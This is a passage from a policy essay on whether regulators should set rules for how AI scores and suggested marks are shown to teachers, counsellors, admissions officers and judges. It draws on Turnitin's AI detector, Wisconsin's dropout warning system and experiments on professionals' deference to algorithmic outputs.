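A counsellor who sees a red label may also know that the pupil's mother has been ill and that his attendance recovered in March. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction left room for such knowledge when it called its dropout scores a "starting point for inquiry". It encouraged schools to combine the scores with newer local information and let them set their own risk threshold. A rule that fixed one display for every school would leave less room for local judgment. The rule might also fail to change decisions. Liu and colleagues cite an argument that if predictions have particular social preferences built in, officials who disagree with those preferences may ignore the predictions altogether. A counsellor who finds a compulsory caveat silly could likewise ignore the whole display.

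Compliance also costs small suppliers more per customer. If a rule required a user test costing $100,000 (an invented figure), a supplier with 2,000 schools would pay $50 per school, and one with 20 would pay $5,000 per school. The small firm might leave the market even if it had the better screen. If every redesign required a new test, the large firm would have a reason to keep its old screen.

Display rules can also take up users' time. Suppose a rule makes teachers wait 30 seconds before accepting an AI mark, and the wait raises the share of wrong marks they catch from 60% to 70%. If one mark in five is wrong, they catch one extra error in every 50 marks, which takes 25 minutes of waiting. If the supplier improves the tool until only one mark in 50 is wrong, each extra error they catch takes more than four hours of waiting. The pause made sense for the original tool, but it would now waste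 much of the time the improved tool saves.

Some regulators have moved in this direction. The FDA loosened its treatment of single recommendations in January 2026. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement criticising state AI laws. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Puts AI Developers at Center of Regulatory Crossfire*, the FTC argues that users expect the most accurate answer available, so a company that quietly steers its answers towards another aim, such as avoiding discriminatory results under Colorado's AI law, may be deceiving them.

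The proposal concerns outputs, but a supplier could say much the same about a law that made it play down an accurate score. That would be a selective reading, because the FTC would allow steering if the company disclosed it clearly and persistently, outside the fine print. Such a disclosure requirement is itself a modest display rule. The agency also cites research in which, more than 90% of the time, users accepted AI answers without further checking. That figure concerns users in general and may not hold for teachers or doctors, but it counts against expecting users to make up for a bad display.

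### Turnitin's low scores

The best example for the light-touch case comes from Turnitin, a US company whose software checks students' work for copying. In April 2023 it added a detector that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. A score of 30% means the detector estimates that AI wrote 30% of the text. A hurried teacher could easily misread it as a 30% chance that the student cheated.

Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that it had run the detector on 800,000 academic papers written before the release of ChatGPT, so the detector should have found no AI writing in them. False positives were more common when the detector reported less than 20% AI writing. Turnitin considered hiding those scores, but teachers objected that this would deprive them of information and of the chance to use their academic judgement. The company kept the scores and put an asterisk beside them.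 Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, wrote, "We trust educators to make the right decisions." The company also raised the minimum length of text from 150 to 300 words because the detector is more accurate on longer texts, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

On 16 July 2024, Turnitin stopped showing scores from 1% to 19%, according to its *2024 release notes* (2024). For scores in that range, the report now shows only an asterisk and a percent sign and highlights no text. Turnitin said it made the change to avoid false positives, and its help page still describes the same threshold.

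No display rule prompted either change. The company tested its own product, found where it was weakest, told its customers and changed the screen within weeks of the launch. A regulator who had consulted teachers in May 2023 and written their preference into law would have prevented the better display of 2024. Defenders of display rules cannot easily answer this objection, at least for rules that specify what appears on the screen.

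But Turnitin was responding to pressure from instructors and administrators, who had named false positives as a main concern, and wrongly accused pupils are not its customers. Turnitin also took fourteen months to go from adding the asterisk to removing the number, and it applied the second change only to new submissions. A teacher comparing an essay from June 2024 with one from September could therefore see "12%" with an asterisk on the first and no number on the second, even though the detector had given both the same score.

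A supplier that is free to correct a display is also free to undo the correction. Turnitin's July 2024 release showed flagged text in two colours, cyan for text that AI had generated and purple for AI text that a paraphrasing tool had then altered. On 4 August 2026 the company merged them into a single blue category (Turnitin, 2026). A year earlier it had added a column of AI scores to the list of submissions. The column stays blurred until the teacher accepts a one-time disclaimer. Each change may have been sensible, but the evidence a teacher sees against a pupil depends on when the pupil submitted the essay, and Turnitin could restore the low scores in its next release.

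Supporters of display rules can also reply that professional judgement depends on facts that only the supplier has. Higher Ed Dive noted in 2023 that Turnitin did not disclose the exact false-positive rate for scores below 20%. The teachers who asked to keep those scores therefore had no way of knowing how far to discount them.

For other scores it did publish false-positive rates, but they are easy to misread. It reported under 1% for documents with more than 20% AI writing and about 4% for sentences. The first is a share of all human-written documents, while the second is a share of the sentences the detector highlights. A teacher with a flagged essay needs the second kind of rate for whole documents, which is the share of flagged documents that were flagged wrongly.

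Turnitin's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of flags that are wrong. By mid-May 2023 its detector had found more than 20% AI writing in 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions, or about 3.7 million. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written submissions, about 350,000 of those flags would have been wrong, or nearly one in ten. The true share may be much lower, since Turnitin reported wrongly flagging less than 1% of human-written work. Still, a teacher who read "up to one in ten" would talk to a pupil differently from one who read "less than 1%". A disclosure rule could require suppliers to state the share of flags that are wrong and leave the rest of the display to them.

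The University of Queensland took a simpler course and made the AI indicator unavailable for the second semester of 2025, according to its *Turnitin Similarity Report and AI Writing Indicator update*.

### Why some would restrict the tool

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument that a better display cannot fix certain tools. The paper defines *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. This covers a university that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades and a school that acts on a dropout score. It excludes most automated essay marking, and a university that copies its admissions officers' past decisions, because neither involves predicting a future event.

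In the paper's invented example, a state abolishes its minimum driving age and instead refuses a licence to anyone whose predicted risk of an accident is too high. The model penalises people from poor neighbourhoods, because address and wealth predict accidents. Families move house to improve their scores. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why, and their classmates bully them. A clearer refusal letter would do a little to explain the decision but would not address the other problems.

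Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight real systems to study, including COMPAS and EAB's Navigate, which predicts which students will drop out. They found concrete or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. The examples below come from their summary. The last column is an assessment of how far a display rule could help.

| Flaw | Example | What a better display could do |
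|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because of a predicted offence, can make offending more likely | Very little |
| The tool predicts a substitute for what matters | A health program predicted patients' costs instead of their needs | Name what the tool predicts |
| The training data differ from local conditions | Some places using a bail tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data | Show local results |
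| Life outcomes are hard to predict | Epic's sepsis alarm performed much worse than the company had claimed | Show how often the tool is wrong |
| The tool works differently for different groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one | Show errors by group |
| People cannot contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Show the data used |
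| People change their behaviour to suit the tool | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young | Nothing |

A display can inform people about several of these flaws, but telling a judge that a tool performs badly in her county does not improve the tool. Wang and colleagues would therefore treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. They supply 27 questions for challenging such a system, as *AI cannot predict the future* explains. Green also puts the burden of proof on those who want the tool, but he mainly asks whether people make better decisions with it.

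The argument applies less strongly to schools than to the driving-licence office. Wang and colleagues accept that a human may use a score as one of several factors, and they say their analysis applies more strongly the more closely a system fits the definition. When a counsellor glances at a dropout score before reading a pupil's file, the system fits less closely. How much less depends on how much the score sways her, which is also what people disagree about in the debate over displays.

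Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) would restrict far more tools, but for a limited time. In *Time for a Pause*, a policy brief for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, they ask federal and state lawmakers to prohibit schools from adopting AI-based educational applications until suitable regulation exists. An independent state body would then have to approve each digital product before schools used it, and review it periodically. If regulators could not inspect how a tool works, schools could use it only after justifying it as the only way to achieve a valid purpose and as an improvement on existing practice.

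They want to act early mainly because they expect schools to become dependent on these systems. Once teaching and administration run on a product, they argue, a school can get rid of it only by dismantling the processes around it. A confusing screen is much easier to replace. They also object to private companies gaining control over public education and pupils' data, which no change to a screen would address. The proposal's weakness is that it would block useful tools along with harmful ones for as long as lawmakers failed to agree on rules.

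### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. Twice a year, schools received a list with a green, yellow or red label next to each pupil's name, according to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an article by pupils from the state. The colour reflected the pupil's estimated chance of graduating on time, scored from 0 to 100. The model used more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, discipline and race.

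The state compared each score with a threshold of 78.5, allowing for a margin of error, usually about three points. A pupil was red if her score plus the margin fell below 78.5, and green if her score minus the margin was above it. Everyone else was yellow. So "moderate risk" meant that a pupil's score was too close to the threshold to place her on either side of it. When a new state test made the margins larger in 2016, more pupils turned yellow and fewer turned red or green, which a counsellor could easily have mistaken for a change in the pupils.

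*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using state records for about 215,000 eighth-graders with known graduation outcomes. The scores ranked pupils fairly well. When one pupil graduated on time and another did not, the on-time graduate had the better score about 80% of the time. Nearly 97% of pupils rated green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated yellow and just under 70% of those rated red.

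Most pupils with a red label therefore graduated on time. The scores behind the labels ranked pupils usefully, but they were too pessimistic. The state told schools that a score of 60 meant 60% of similar pupils had graduated on time, but White pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80% had scores of around 35.

To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below each cut-off. These pupils had almost identical scores but different colour labels, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should come from the label and what schools did in response.

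| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Green to yellow | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Yellow to red | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Five points would be a large gain, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no gain. The comparison comes close to a field test of the display because it isolates the effect of the colour. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, since counsellors who ignored the colours and worked from the scores could have helped many pupils without causing a jump at the cut-off. A second test, of whether the scores affected graduation more widely, was also inconclusive.

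The study's main argument against individual scores rests on another comparison, between two models. Perdomo and colleagues trained one on everything known about each pupil and the other only on facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as the school's size and the district's income. They then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS marked red. On-time graduation rates were 61% in the first group and 68% in the second. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for every pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group yields five more graduates per 100 pupils. The state could therefore have sent the money to struggling schools without scoring individual pupils.

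That conclusion depends on how the help works. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. The individual list then yields 4.9 extra graduates per 100 pupils, about a fifth more than the 4.0 from the list based on surroundings. A policy based on surroundings also overlooks struggling pupils in strong schools. The policy works in Wisconsin because poverty there is so concentrated that five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying the result to places as different as New York City.

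The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) summarises reporting that found more false alarms for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. Perdomo and colleagues found that among pupils who were equally likely to graduate, White pupils had worse scores and so would have come first for help. These findings sound contradictory, but they can both be true if the false-alarm rate is the share of eventual graduates who got a red label. An invented example with 1,000 pupils in each group shows how.

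| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will not graduate on time | 250 | 60 |
| Red labels | 400 | 80 |
| Red labels on pupils who will graduate | 200 | 60 |
| Share of graduates with a red label | 27% | 6% |
| Share of red labels that are wrong | 50% | 75% |

Graduates in group A are far more likely to get a red label, although a red label is more often correct in that group. Which group has the stronger complaint depends on what the label leads to. If it leads to tutoring, group B gets help on weaker evidence, but if it mainly leads to stigma, group A bears most of the harm. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a Kenosha high school, told The Markup that the labels made pupils of colour feel "like they automatically have less".

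It is hard to know what effect the labels had in practice. The state recommended that schools attend first to pupils labelled red and offered training, but Liu and colleagues note that it issued no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that staff lacked proper training in what the labels meant and how to respond. She also quotes Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sees a potential civil-rights violation if a system uses race, stigmatises pupils and has no demonstrable benefit to offset the stigma.

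Wisconsin withdrew the data on 12 October 2023. In its letter, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) called this a pause while it explored tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils, and told districts to keep using local data. The dashboard is still unavailable.

Advocates of display rules can point out that several of these faults were in what the screen showed. In one update, the state could have replaced "high risk" with "about 70 of 100 pupils with this label graduate on time", corrected the scores and explained what yellow meant. That might have reduced the stigma and would have given counsellors more accurate information. Counsellors also still had to choose whom to help after the tool was withdrawn. They now use local spreadsheets, which may have misleading colours too, and a published ranking of schools could stigmatise a whole school.

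The reply is fair but incomplete, because an accurate label doesn't provide help such as tutoring. Perdomo and colleagues concluded that Wisconsin's main difficulty was finding help that reliably changes pupils' lives, and that identifying the pupils who needed it was comparatively easy.

### The bans in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of AI, mainly out of worry that children who use chatbots will learn less. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 children, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Hours later Los Angeles barred pupils of all ages from using AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported. Wang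 and colleagues have a different objection, which is to what institutions do to people with predictions.

New York's policy also restricts staff, in a less noticed clause. Teachers may use approved AI tools to plan lessons, but *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the city's guide for families, rules out AI for grading, behaviour monitoring, placement, promotion, graduation and "other decisions about students". The guide defines AI to include making predictions, so the clause appears to cover a dropout-risk score as well as a proposed essay mark. Draft staff guidelines had already advised against using AI for grading, behaviour monitoring and counselling, according to ABC7 New York's *New York City schools announce AI guidelines for educators, school leaders*.

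This clause comes much closer than the moratorium to what advocates of restriction want, and if staff follow it, the display hardly matters. But it may be difficult to follow. Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that suppliers are building AI into so many school products that even a ban on pupils' use is very hard to carry out. The city reviews new software for privacy and security but not yet for bias or effectiveness, so a teacher may not realise that a helpful-looking number came from a model.

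Oklahoma has chosen a middle course. According to *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026), state law bars AI from being the primary basis for a grade or for a decision to promote a pupil or hold her back. Teachers can use the tool under such a rule, so how its output is displayed still matters. A teacher who lowers a pass to a fail after seeing the tool's mark could say that her own reading was the primary basis.

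## Does presentation change what professionals decide?

A rule like Oklahoma's assumes that a teacher can tell how much an AI's mark has influenced her own. If a label or a default can shift her judgement without her noticing, that assumption is wrong, and the case for leaving display choices to professionals is much weaker. If she reaches the same decision however the AI's mark is presented, most display rules would cost money and change little.

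Two large randomised experiments published in June 2026 seem to have opposite results. Greek teachers marked pupils' work differently when they thought a suggested mark came from AI. Admissions officers at a US university made much the same decisions whether they saw a higher or a lower score for the same applicant.

### The same wrong mark, from a colleague or from AI

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece, mainly through school email lists and regional school boards. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers to an exercise in her own subject, a list of which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. She then entered the mark she thought the work deserved.

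The researchers varied two things at random. They attributed the 5 either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system, and they made it either too low or too high. In the harsh version four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. They measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark, in either direction:

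fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who raised the harsh 5 to 7 had a gap of 1, while one who left it at 5 had a gap of 3.

| | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Estimated effect of the AI label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.386 | 1.586 | +0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.942 | 1.818 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

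Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference. The interval for lenient marks includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but the researchers report that a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two versions.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an announcement from one of the researchers' universities, describes the harsh result as a 22% wider gap. That figure is the estimated effect, about 0.30, divided by the average gap under the "colleague" label. The estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for subject, county and the teachers' own characteristics. Adjusting is legitimate and makes the estimate more precise, but without it the averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%.

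An average shift of 0.3 doesn't show how many teachers gave a different grade. One teacher in ten could have left the 5 in place instead of raising it to 8, which would badly hurt a few pupils, or every teacher could have given 0.3 points less, which would slightly hurt all of them.

The suggested mark may also matter more than its label. Under both labels, about half of the three-point error remained in the teachers' marks, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Teachers may have stayed near the 5 just because they had seen it, in which case removing the word "AI" would leave most of the problem in place. The experiment cannot confirm this because no group marked the same work without a suggested mark.

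Some press coverage reversed the finding. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, wrote that experts intervened more when an AI's mark was too harsh, but the teachers actually intervened less.

### Which teachers deferred, and why

The AI label had a larger effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and not clearly different from zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

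Monash Business School calls this one of the most striking findings and quotes Megalokonomou as saying that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. Goulas and colleagues are more careful in the paper, warning that some of the intervals overlap, including those for age. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't differ. A head teacher who had her oldest staff check AI marks would therefore be relying on weak evidence.

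The researchers' explanation of the main result is also doubtful. After entering a mark, each teacher rated the grader from −5 to +5 on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect passed through each quality, a method called mediation analysis. In its simplest form:

indirect effect = change in the rating due to the label × change in the gap associated with the rating

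They estimate the indirect effect at 0.218 through perceived ability (73% of the total effect) and 0.143 through responsibility (about 47%). The shares can add up to more than 100% because the two effects were estimated separately. They conclude that teachers let the grader's harsh marks stand because the AI label made it seem more competent.

But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions. If the label reduces the rating, the first number in the product is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second number is negative too. That would mean that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected its mark more, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. The researchers point out that the AI's disadvantage was smaller for harsh marks, and suggest that people take strictness as a sign of competence, but the AI was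 still rated lower for those marks. The order of the questions is also a problem, because a teacher who had just left the 5 unchanged might rate the grader kindly to justify herself. The researchers call the analysis suggestive.

They base design advice on this explanation, recommending that AI tools "signal both competence and accountability" so that teachers examine AI advice as critically as they would a person's. If their explanation is right, the advice would do harm, because teachers would defer more to the harsh marks of a tool that looked more competent. If it is wrong, the experiment doesn't support the advice. A regulator should want such signals tested before encouraging them.

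Being sceptical about AI did not protect the teachers either. At the end of the survey, they were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils' work and neutral on whether it could grade fairly.

The main finding comes from an artificial task. The teachers' answers did not affect any pupil, half of the teachers finished the survey in about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. In real marking, teachers could rely more on the AI because they are tired and the right answer is harder to see, or less because they know the pupil and have to defend the mark.

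### Two scores for the same applicant

In the other experiment, admissions officers were deciding real cases. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a highly selective US university during its 2022 admissions round. Next to each application, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. They could use it to decide which files to read first or to notice an applicant they might have overlooked, but no applicant advanced or failed on the score alone.

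Knowingly giving applicants scores that were too low would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models of the same type, using the same kinds of information, such as school grades, essays and activities. They trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model it came from.

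If one model gave an applicant a 5 and the other a 7, chance alone decided whether officers saw the 5 or the 7. The researchers could therefore measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

sensitivity = admission rate when officers see the higher score − admission rate when they see the lower score

The estimate was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. The researchers conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

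That is right in absolute terms, but so few applicants get in that a small absolute effect can be a large relative one. When officers saw the lower score, about 40 of every 1,000 applicants got in. The estimate implies 44 with the higher score, and the interval runs from about 37 to 50. The data are thus consistent with no effect, but also with a random draw that raised an applicant's chances by a quarter.

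Lee and colleagues also checked whether officers responded more when the two scores were further apart, and found no consistent pattern. Their breakdown has a sign error for applicants whom the first model scored higher, where the effects contradict the admission rates printed beside them. With the signs corrected, seeing the higher score raised admission by about 2.4 percentage points when the scores were three apart, but lowered it by about 4.3 when they were five apart, a group of only 462 applicants. The researchers' conclusion still holds, because the effect should grow with the gap if officers were simply following the score. The correction also changes the average effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, from the reported −0.5 percentage points to about +0.5.

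The researchers offer two explanations for the weak effect. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it real weight but ignored small differences between scores. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because every application had a score. Applicants with higher scores were more successful, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were trained on the same office's past decisions, so they would predict new ones fairly well even if no officer looked at the scores.

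The experiment's main limitation for the debate about displays is that it varied only the value of the score, which every officer saw as a number from 1 to 10. If a different number hardly changes a decision, showing the same number in green probably won't either. But turning the number into an instruction could have a much larger effect, as happened in Kentucky.

### A recommendation added to an unchanged score

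Kentucky's courts used a 12-question checklist to predict whether arrested people would miss a court date or be arrested again. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the list. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. A total of up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer told the judge the risk level by phone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the person had to post money to get out of jail.

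In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but did not change how the courts calculated risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to estimate the recommendation's effect.

Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. But the law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the rise could have come from judges hearing a prediction they would not have heard before.

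To separate the two, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk:

1. After the law, judges released people just below the line without money bail 12.7 points more often than people just above it.
2. Before the law, when neither group had a recommendation, the difference was already 6.5 points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2.
3. Judges seem to have used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect to somewhere between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

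Since 16% of people just above the line got such release, this is an increase of 30% to 40%. The estimate for the period before the law is imprecise because it covers less than three months.

The most telling cases were defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could see that they were low-risk without the recommendation, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge might face, because if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended release.

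Judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or avoid the small effort of giving a reason. The explanation matters for schools because a software supplier's recommendation might have less effect than a legislature's. It carries less authority and might protect a teacher less from blame.

A change in bail decisions does not always change who is in jail, partly because some people given money bail pay it and go home. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the risk assessment tools. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright, which found that judges overrode Kentucky's lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A default recommendation can therefore make decisions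 more lenient on average and still widen the difference between groups.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" label, which meant that workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault filled in zeros for some of the data used to calculate the scores, so some families' scores were wrong.

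In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that the screen should have shown and compared them with workers' decisions. If workers had relied only on the displayed scores, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct.

Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, but only about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually right. After a social worker visited the families under investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

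Workers were worse at rejecting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of cases with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. The difference is understandable because a worker who drops a "mandatory" case has to persuade a supervisor and risks missing an abused child, while one who adds a case risks only an unnecessary visit. Many of the errors were also small, and some wrongly labelled cases may have deserved a visit anyway.

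The workers took the score into account but did not always follow it. Before the county introduced the "mandatory" label, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for it. Afterwards, they investigated 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past records, so they could not test why the workers did so well. They suggest it helped that workers still heard the call, could look up the correct facts in the county's records, and had learned the job before the score existed. They are unsure whether a list of reasons beside the score would have helped, because it might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from opening the records.

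### What could reconcile the results

| Study | What varied | What else the person had | What an override required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Source label | A list of correct answers | Typing another mark | Harsh marks stayed 0.3 points further from fair |
| Lee and colleagues | Which of two scores | The whole application | Nothing extra | +0.42 points on admission, not clearly different from zero |
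| Albright | Recommended action | A short phone call | A brief spoken reason | 4.6 to 6.2 points more lenient bail near the line |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Errors in the score | The call and full records | A supervisor's approval for the highest risks | Workers corrected many errors, mostly scores that were too low |

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Only the teachers' experiment and the Kentucky study changed the presentation while keeping the underlying result the same, and both found an effect. The other two concern how much people rely on the result itself. Even the admissions experiment does not rule out a relative effect of up to about a quarter.

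Access to other information probably helps people check an output. Admissions officers had essays and letters of recommendation, and the hotline workers had records that contradicted the faulty score. But people also need a reason to check. The Greek teachers had a list that practically gave them the right mark, yet they had little reason to try hard and left much of the error in place.

High stakes give professionals a reason to judge independently, but they do not always do so. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards their decisions returned to normal. This fits Albright's account, in which people follow advice that would protect them if things went wrong. The admissions score did not recommend anything, so officers could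 not easily use it to defend a decision that went wrong.

The time available also differed. Kentucky's judges had minutes to decide, and they depended on what a court officer chose to tell them. Earlier evidence also suggests that time matters, since the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's number more weight when they had to hurry.

Expertise explains less, since all four studies involved professionals, and the Greek teachers had an average of 20 years' experience. The hotline workers' training in doing the job without a score may matter more than years of service. If so, deference in a school might increase as staff who learned to mark without AI retire. Independence also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode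 it.

Defaults are the clearest difference. Unlike a score, a recommendation gives the decision-maker an answer to accept or reject. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which releases fell by half after officials removed the tool's release recommendations. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study does not show how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations, but its size is consistent with the change in Kentucky.

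On this evidence, the display probably matters most when a teacher with 120 essays to mark has to change a filled-in mark to disagree with it, and least when a counsellor who knows a pupil sees a dropout score among many other facts. A rule for schools would do more good if it dealt with filled-in marks before colours.

Professionals do not always defer to harsh outputs, and a rule that assumes they do would be unwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of arithmetic errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations, which found that judges tended to accept mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences and to discount mistakenly high ones. The influence of outputs can also fade. Lee and colleagues describe research on sentencing in Virginia, where risk scores affected judges' decisions but judges used them less over time.

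### What a decisive school study would vary

None of these studies shows how the display of an AI mark affects teachers who are marking in ordinary conditions. To find out, researchers could give teachers old essays with agreed marks and vary the following at random:

- whether the teacher sees a suggested mark at all
- whether the mark has no source label, the label "AI" or the label "colleague"
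- whether the mark appears beside an empty box or is already filled in
- whether the mark is correct, too low or too high, and whether the error moves the pupil across the pass mark
- how much time the teacher has, and whether she must defend her marks to a colleague

The group without a suggested mark would show how much of the remaining error comes from seeing a number, which the Greek experiment could not show. Including correct marks would show how many of them each display leads teachers to change to wrong ones. Comparing the empty box with the filled-in one would test whether Kentucky's result also holds for a default set by a supplier.

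Such a study would have to be large. The published results imply that teachers' gaps in the harsh version varied with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. At the power and significance level used earlier, detecting a difference of 0.3 between two displays takes about:

n = 7.85 × (1.5² + 1.5²) ÷ 0.3² ≈ 390 teachers per group

That is about 780 teachers in all if each marks one essay. But the explanations discussed above are about *when* the display matters, for example whether the AI label has an effect only under time pressure. Testing that requires four groups and a comparison of two differences, which is less precise. Detecting a 0.3-point change in the label's effect would require about 785 teachers per group, or about 3,140 in total. Having each teacher mark many essays under different conditions would reduce the number considerably.

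The planned research only partly fills the gap. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a registered trial that ran from January to July 2026. The trial compares the marks teachers give identical work under different pupils' names, so it is mainly about bias against certain pupils. Monash Business School says the team also intends to test simple, low-cost ways to change how teachers engage with AI tools.

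Tests on old essays cannot show what teachers do when a real pupil's diploma depends on the mark, and nobody should plant wrong marks on real pupils to find out. Instead, a district could randomise two equally accurate displays, just as Lee and colleagues randomised two equally defensible models in the admissions experiment. Half of its counsellors might see a red "high risk" label, and the other half "40 of 100 pupils with this flag left school". The district could then compare which pupils the counsellors called in, what help they arranged and how many of the pupils stayed. Every pupil's counsellor would see accurate information, and the district would have to choose one of the displays anyway.

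## Do warnings, explanations and forced pauses improve decisions?

A regulator who accepts that displays influence teachers still has to know which display to require. Most proposals either add something to the screen, such as a warning, an explanation or a confidence figure, or make the teacher do something before she can accept the AI's mark. The aim is for people to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many right ones, and how hard that is depends on how often the tool is right. For a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong output means getting the answer right:

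change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

A warning's effect on decisions depends on how often the tool is right and how much the warning changes people's acceptance of right and wrong outputs. Suppose a tool is right nine times in ten, and a warning lowers people's acceptance of right outputs by one percentage point. Decisions improve only if the warning also lowers their acceptance of wrong outputs by more than nine points.

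### Warnings about machine error

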